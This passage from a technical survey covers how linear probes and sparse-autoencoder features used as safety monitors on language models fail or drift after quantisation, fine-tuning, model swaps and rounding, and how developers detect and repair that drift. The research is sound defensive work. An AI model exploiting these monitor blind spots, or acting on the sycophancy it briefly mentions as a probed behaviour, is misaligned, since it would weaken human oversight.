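A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading, because it may come from the probe's own ability to fit the data, even if the model does not use the concept. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, for instance, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning each word's label.

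They then subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity. Suppose two probes are both 97% accurate on parts of speech, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 95%. The second probe could have done nearly as well by memorising words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

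Shuffling the labels of whole texts would be a weaker check than a control task. It can show that a probe fits noise in its training set, but the probe can't apply anything it learns from random text labels to new texts. In a control task, the same words appear again in the test data, so a probe that has memorised them also does well there. A detector that has learned a list of alarming words has the same weakness, because it too relies on memorised words.

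Control tasks test whether the probe is too flexible. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, instead ask whether the activations are so varied that a probe can read almost anything from them. In a simulation, they passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a neural network. When the network's output had about 100 dimensions, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained. A linear combination of enough random functions can closely approximate almost any smooth quantity.

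To tell the two situations apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activations from the concepts and measure how much of the variation the concepts explain. With 1,024 dimensions, the two numbers explained 99% of the variation in a network trained to report them when training penalized large weights, and 78% when it didn't. In the untrained network, they explained only about 20%. A linear probe was nearly perfect in all three cases.

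They then tested image models on simple drawn scenes, using probes for the positions of people and animals. They drew each scene in two styles, so they could train a probe on one style and test it on the other. The table compares one trained model, DINOv3, with an untrained copy:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in positions explained by activations | 88% | 33% |
| Variation in activations explained by positions | 18% | 2% |
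| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Choosing the probe's penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained model's score from 33% to 66%, so the model needs no training for much of what the first test measures. The trained model does much better than the untrained one in the reverse test, predicting activations from positions, but the positions account for less than a fifth of the variation in its activations. The trained model seems to encode the positions in a form the probe can read, along with much other information.

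Kutluozen and colleagues tested only image models, and their reverse measure works poorly for rare concepts. A concept such as harmful intent is absent from most texts, so it can explain only a little of the variance even if the model has a direction for it. Massive activations make this worse. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, leaving only about 0.1% for everything else. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underweights sparse concepts and recommend transfer tests for these.

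Transfer is also the more useful test for someone building a detector, because a probe that works on new sources is valuable whether or not the model organises its activations around the concept. That organisation matters more for an SAE. The DeepMind team's results on rebuilt activations suggest that an SAE may discard a readable concept if it accounts for little of the variation.

### Are individual neurons already readable?

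Interest in SAEs began with a problem in reading neurons, which are different from the directions probes usually read. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Superposition became the leading explanation for these mixed responses, and SAEs were a way to separate the concepts.

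Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons do one main thing. In the best-known example of superposition, a network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

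Cammarata also retrained the image model in which many of the early examples appeared. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not start to combine unrelated ones.

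Cammarata splits each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into two halves, its positive and negative values, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains those letters. Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but someone else could count two.

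Two other papers offer similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's for tracing how a model computes its output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Their short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when compared with random text. They accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

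The sparsity result came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the biggest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. If each neuron stands for a concept, bigger models have more concepts present at once, which makes the concepts harder to read with a linear classifier unless the number of dimensions also grows quickly.

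Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

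These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but they don't show that it is absent. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. Suppose a model stores two concepts in two neurons, as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because there are as many dimensions as concepts and the directions are at right angles. A linear probe can read each concept perfectly.

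Interference would still affect a probe on the residual stream even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, because many neurons write to the same stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the neurons' fixed vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. The sum of their outputs has the form Az, with neurons in place of concepts.

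The neuron results matter more for choosing a dictionary. If most neurons are understandable, researchers may not need to train an SAE to get features a person can inspect. Neurons are also already part of the model, whereas an SAE's features depend partly on the random seed used in training.

For detection, though, what makes a neuron fire also matters. The "John" neuron adds a consistent meaning, but someone using it to find discussions of password cracking would also flag questions about the Bible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

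## Does a probe still work after the model is updated?

In the tests so far, the texts changed while the model stayed the same. But developers also change a model after someone has trained a detector on it. They compress it to make it cheaper to run, train it further for a particular use, or replace it with a newer release.

To find out whether a probe still works afterwards, researchers freeze it, which means keeping its weights, bias and layer exactly as they were. They then run the same labelled prompts through both versions of the model and compare the results:

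change in AUROC = AUROC on the new activations − AUROC on the old activations

The prompts are identical, so any change in the probe's results comes from the model. The old probe can be applied to the new model only if both versions produce activations with the same number of dimensions.

A frozen probe can fail even if the update removes no information. The probe from the earlier example, with weights (1, −1) and bias −0.5, gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 0.5. Suppose an update swaps the two numbers in every activation. The same text now has the activation (1, 2), and its score falls to −1.5, on the other side of the boundary. A new probe with weights (−1, 1) and the same bias would work as well on the new model as the old probe did on the old one.

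### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared two common kinds of update, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of extra weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

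Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. There were four kinds of probe, for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that resemble them. Each probe used the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Every combination of model, probe, layer, update and random training sample counts as one cell, and Duan tested 2,520 cells:

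| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this also keeps its activations nearly the same. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. Merging LoRA's extra weights into the model gave almost the same results as applying them while the model runs, so the damage came from the new weights rather than the software that applies them.

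Probes for personal data were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for unsafe prompts. These figures include the quantised models, but quantisation hardly affected any probe. Among the fine-tuned models alone, AUROC fell by that much in at least 82% of the personal-data cells.

Part of the difference between probes comes from the metric. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

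AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The personal-data probes started with a median AUROC of 0.848, and the unsafe-prompt probes with 0.993. If both lost a fifth of their separation d, their AUROCs would fall by 0.053 and 0.018, so only the personal-data probes would cross the 0.05 line. But they also lost more separation. By this formula, the median drops correspond to losses of about 32% for personal data and 8% for unsafe prompts.

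Duan offers two possible reasons. Personal data is a narrow, surface-level property of a text, and a model may store this property in directions along which its activations vary little. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal data. But fine-tuning for safety did little damage to the unsafe-prompt probes, so training a model on a concept does not always break the probe for it.

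The fine-tuned models still contained the information. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Training new probes requires labels, so Duan also tried realignment, which does not. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fitted a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then scores Ax instead of x. In the example above, A would swap the two numbers back.

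Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard for a repair was low (recovering half the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70), but the results were much better. Personal-data probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting A, the repair failed, so the method depends on both activations in a pair coming from the same text.

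Leask and Al Moubayed reached a similar conclusion by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. Simple transformations of the whole activation space, such as rotating or stretching it, don't affect probes in this form. In some cases, such transformations partly explained why a probe trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, worked poorly on a fine-tuned one.

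### The same AUROC with 15 times as many false alarms

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still flag far too many texts. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this with probes for harmful prompts in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze both the probe and the threshold, and replaced the model with another public version of it. They covered 16 such updates and repeated two of them with a second dataset, for 18 combinations of update and dataset.

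The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any cell, so none of the probes would have failed Duan's tests. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, and in another it fell by about 95%. These are six of the 18:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
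| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B chat, one more training stage | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |

The multipliers are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false flags per million harmless messages instead of 10,000. The rate rose by more percentage points on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions with alarming words. At one middle layer, the frozen probe went from flagging 5% of the safe questions to flagging 48%.

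A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed. To flag 1% of them, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new average, and 9.2% of harmless prompts exceed it. Harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. If harmful prompts score two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, the full results are:

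| Change in every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |

The middle row looks much like the Mistral update from base to chat. A drop in scores is easier to overlook, because users don't complain when the probe fails to flag a harmful request.

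An update can also change how widely the scores spread:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Here T is the frozen threshold, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores on the new model. If σ grows by half while μ stays the same, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6%. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to have the new average and standard deviation, and compared the resulting false-positive rate with the real one. The second phase of their study tested nine updates at several layers, giving 63 cases. Rescaling reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of these cases, while adjusting only the average did so in 73%.

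### Resetting the threshold

Developers can correct the probe's false-positive rate by choosing a new threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of them. In the nine cells of the study's first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method needs no new labels because the developer already knows the stored prompts are harmless.

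After the Mistral update, recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but only because the probe flagged many more prompts of every kind. Resetting the threshold lowered recall to 35.1%, slightly below its original level.

Realignment did not reliably fix the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried it on the 18 cells and on nine fine-tuning runs of their own. The rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with an ordinary fitted matrix, and in 13 with a matrix that could only rotate the activations. Someone who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold.

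Updates that start from a base model seem riskier. The false-positive rate at least doubled in nine of the ten cells that started from a base model. In the eight that started from a chat model, it doubled in one and fell sharply in another. But Shire and Kim gave most of the base-model pairs raw text and the chat models properly formatted conversations, so the input format may explain part of this difference. An unpublished study they cite also found that the threshold drifted less after updates to models that already had chat training.

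What the model is fine-tuned on also matters. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B with LoRA, either on general instructions or on safety data. After only 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times the target with the safety data. Safety training had apparently moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe's boundary. Training for 400 steps did no more damage than training for 25. Shire and Kim did only one training run for each dataset and length, so the exact numbers could easily differ in another run.

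A higher target false-positive rate reduces the problem but does not remove it. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the actual rate still doubled or more in five of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one.

### How a probe can survive a rotation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested much heavier fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The task was to separate the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones.

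To measure how much each model had changed, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe prompts, and compared the direction of this difference before and after the update. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

A probe can still work after an update rotates the difference between two classes, because its score depends only on movement along its weights. Suppose the average activations of the two classes differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.4) in its successor, a rotation of 35 degrees. A frozen probe with weights (1, 0) gives the second number no weight, so the average scores of the two classes still differ by 2. The probe works as well as before, as long as the first number has not become more variable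 within each class.

A newly trained probe could use the second number as well and do better. If the activations in each class spread equally in every direction, the frozen probe keeps only part of the separation that a new probe would find:

d_frozen = d_new × cos θ

For θ = 35°, the formula predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82% of the separation, which lowers AUROC only modestly. On the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a new probe scored 0.930, so the formula predicts about 0.886 for the frozen one. The frozen probe scored 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model. On all four distilled models, the frozen probes did better than predicted, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

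In all eight cases, new probes scored higher on the successors than the original probes had on the base models. The extra separation in the successors may have helped offset the effect of the rotation.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between long and short prompts. Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so a large angle is normal after this kind of training and is weak evidence of whether a probe still works.

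The false alarm rate did change. Tsatsos tested the probes on harmless prompts that sound harmful, using each probe's default threshold of 50% predicted probability. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

### Comparing each text with a set of anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less dependent on one model's activations. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activation x and the activations a₁, a₂ and so on of the anchors:

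rᵢ = arccos(x·aᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

They then train the probe on these angles. With 300 anchors, every text has 300 angles, however many dimensions the model's activations have. If an update rotated all activations together, the angles would stay the same, as long as the anchors were recomputed too.

They tested the method on XSTest by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA and QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table shows how much AUROC each kind of frozen probe lost on average, as a range over the four kinds of fine-tuning:

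| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer at a time | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Anchors, one layer at a time | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Anchors, six layers joined together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

Joining six layers into one long vector before computing the angles worked much better than using anchors at a single layer. On the larger model, single-layer anchors did worse than an ordinary probe, so the benefit may come largely from using several layers. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together would be a fairer comparison than the average of six separate probes.

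The results also do not fit the idea that anchors work by cancelling a rotation. Cancelling a rotation would require recomputing the anchors with the new model, but the probes in the table use the old anchors. Recomputing them made little difference to the six-layer probes in some tests and increased their losses in others. These tests measured only AUROC, so the method might still need a new threshold after an update.

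### Moving a probe to a different model

Anchors also make it possible to move a probe to an unrelated model, which matters if a company switches to another developer's model. Bakker and Louizos found that transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. But some failed badly. A transferred probe for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained directly on that model scored 0.787.

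Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, got better results by rotating the probe instead. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and looked for the matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations of sentence i in the two models, after subtracting each model's average, and R may only rotate or reflect. This is the orthogonal Procrustes method. If the old probe has weights w, the new one has weights Rw.

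Alpman and Altun tested 30 pairings of six models from four families. On three tasks whose labels depend only on the prompt, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the new model. Across four tasks, the rotated probes also beat Bakker and Louizos's anchors by 0.11 with logistic regression and 0.19 with difference of means.

More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank some directions much more than others and so distorted the probes' directions. Simple probes also transferred better. Difference of means matched or beat logistic regression on all four main tasks, even where logistic regression had been better on the original model. Logistic regression can put large weights on directions in which activations vary little, so small mismatches between the models can greatly change its scores.

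The method did much worse at predicting sycophancy, where the label records whether a particular model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Much of the problem is that two models often give in to the user on different prompts, so the correct labels change with the model even if the probe is moved perfectly.

### Rounding errors

Activations can differ slightly even when nobody updates the model. Computers round numbers throughout a calculation, and the rounding depends on how many prompts the model processes together (the batch size) and how many bits it uses for each number (the precision). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to detect spam and the sentiment of film reviews, then compared the probes' classifications of the same texts under different settings.

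Changing the batch size altered 0.076% of verdicts at the last token of the prompt and 2.8% at the twentieth token of the model's reply. Most of the changes in the reply happened because rounding sometimes alters which word the model picks next, and the two replies then diverge. At the twentieth token, verdicts changed for 12.9% of texts where the replies had diverged and 0.15% where they had not. With 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

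Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed between runs by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because new mistakes and new correct answers mostly cancelled out. Spam and sentiment are fairly easy to detect, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder texts.

### Why some probes survived and others did not

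Duan found that fine-tuning often damages probes, while in two other studies AUROC hardly changed after larger updates. The amount of training cannot explain this, since DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 examples. But the studies also built their probes differently:

| Study | Tokens used | Layer | Typical change in AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Last token of a chat prompt | Six fixed layers | Median of −0.037 to −0.057 |
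| Shire and Kim | Average over the prompt | Best layer on the old model | −0.006 to +0.005 |
| Tsatsos | Average over the last eight tokens | Best layer on the old model | −0.011 to +0.027 |

How well a probe works after an update clearly depends on the layer. When Shire and Kim tested layers other than the best one, AUROC fell by up to 0.106. With weaker regularisation, which lets a probe use larger weights, the biggest drop was 0.157. Duan's averages include layers that a developer would probably not have chosen.

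Whether a probe still works probably also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and their fully trained versions. The probes lost little separation at the tokens of the text being judged (at most 0.15 standard deviations, averaged over models), but they transferred only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Fine-tuning a model to answer differently may change the activations at this position most.

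One of Shire and Kim's updates fits this explanation. When OLMo-2 went from a base model to its first stage of chat training, AUROC rose by 0.003 for a probe that averaged over the prompt. It fell by 0.048 for a probe that used the last position, although that probe also had a newly chosen layer and penalty.

Two studies tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B with XSTest prompts and got different results. The AUROC of Duan's unsafe-prompt probes fell by at least 0.05 in no more than 12% of the fine-tuned cells. Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes lost more than 0.05 AUROC on average in three of four kinds of fine-tuning. All four kinds were aimed at refusing harmful requests, whereas Duan's fine-tuning also covered general instructions and the removal of personal data. This difference may partly explain the disagreement, but neither study tested that.

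The disagreement about AUROC also matters less than it seems, because a probe with a stable AUROC can still need attention. Shire and Kim and Tsatsos both found more false alarms even though AUROC was stable.

### What to check after an update

The most useful check takes little effort. A developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model, count how many the probe flags at its current threshold, and reset the threshold if the rate has changed. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out such a change in 89% of the others. A rule based only on large drops in AUROC identified 2% of the cases with such a change.

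The check needs a large sample of harmless prompts. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, the probe will usually flag between 4 and 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, so a count of 15 is only weak evidence that the rate is above 1%. With 5,000 prompts, the usual range is 36 to 64. The prompts also have to resemble the ones the detector will run on and use the same chat format. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the probe flagged too many of the safe prompts in XSTest.

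The developer should also keep a labelled set of harmful prompts and measure recall on it with the new threshold, because harmless prompts cannot show whether the probe still finds harmful ones. A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in recall. In Duan's tests, the AUROC of the probes for harmful requests fell by a median of 0.024, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. If recall has dropped, the developer can try realignment, or train a new probe if labels are available, and then set the threshold again.

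Each detector needs its own check, because the same update can ruin one and leave another intact. A developer with many detectors could start with those for personal data and those related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would lose the most AUROC, using only information available before testing the updated model. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. The predictions are accurate enough to help a developer decide which probes to test first, but not to replace the tests.

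A probe deserves at least a quick check after the model is quantised. Duan's low failure rate is based on AUROC, so it does not show how probes performed at a frozen threshold. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, 4-bit quantisation also lowered AUROC on the smaller Qwen model by 0.036, mostly at one layer. Another unpublished study that Shire and Kim cite found that compressing a model by removing some of its weights lowered the share of prompts that a frozen probe flagged. The probe could also keep a good AUROC on harmful requests even when the compressed model no longer reliably refused them.

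A probe that predicts the model's own behaviour needs new labels after every update, because the new model may behave differently on the same prompts. If the probe monitors replies as the model generates them, the developer should also compare its classifications text by text under the batch sizes and numerical precision used in practice.

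## Do dictionaries keep the same features across training runs and model updates?

Like a linear probe, an SAE probe depends on its labelled examples and on the model, but it also depends on a dictionary trained beforehand. Many researchers hope that this dictionary lists the model's own concepts. If it does, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some ambitious plans rest on this assumption, such as listing every feature in a model to check that it will never lie.

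### Matching the features of two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two SAEs with different seeds can learn the same features in a different order, so researchers first have to pair the features up. They do this by the cosine similarity of the features' directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Pairing them in the order listed gives cosines of 0 and 0.6, while swapping the partners gives 0.8 and 1. The second pairing is the better match because its total is higher (1.8 versus 0.6). For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.

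Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose pair features across dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and a match this close almost never happens by chance. Among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it.

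### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. On the small model Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features in each dictionary, the two runs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%.

When researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

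Many unmatched features have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted where the feature fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Whether a dictionary contains a good feature for a given concept therefore depends partly on chance.

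SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features when their dictionaries were larger or when they allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

These results probably understate how much independently trained dictionaries differ, because the runs used the same data. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that changing the training text altered the features more than changing the seed did. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so studies that relied on those SAEs could not measure how much another seed would have changed their results.

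### Different features in the same space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

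The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, well above the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoder directions to match, which probably explains some of the difference. The type of SAE also mattered:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
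| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE had the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, had about a third as many unstable features as TopK and explained almost as much variance. Training the TopK SAE on ten times as much data lowered its share of unstable features only to about 8%.

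Unstable features mostly respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features. They also contribute little, on average, to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and the damage to both was still much smaller. An unstable feature could still be useful to a detector, though, because a feature for a rare concept would also have a small average effect.

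Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other training runs, but the space they occupy does. The main directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as its own. The SAEs had divided the same region of activation space into different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how features can change between seeds. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, placing 80 in general positions and the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features the SAEs learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because there are many ways to divide a plane among a few directions. The researchers caution that some instability in real models may have other causes.

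They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Very few of the resulting features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly at predicting when they would fire. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a trained model uses the concept described. Finding the same feature in a second run is better evidence, but it requires another training run.

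### Predicting which features will reappear

Predicting stability from a single run takes less compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. They then used logistic regression on six simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly each feature fires, to predict which features would reappear in both of the other runs. The AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

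The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear was crowding, the average cosine between the feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It had an AUROC of 0.816, and crowded features were more likely to reappear. The researchers had expected the opposite, because there seem to be more ways to divide a crowded region. They suggest that SAEs may place many features around concepts that are important to how the model works, so that they turn up in every run.

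A feature in a crowded region might also pass the 0.7 test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked this by correlating the features' activations across tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for second-best matches, so most matches seem to be correct.

The prediction task was easier than the score suggests, because Lim and colleagues left out features that reappeared in only one of the two other runs. The classifier also needed adjusting for a new model family. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, but rose to 0.772 after they rescaled the six statistics using GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Someone building an SAE probe could use the classifier's output to favour stable features, but the researchers did not test whether stable features make better detectors.

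### Can an unstable feature still make a good detector?

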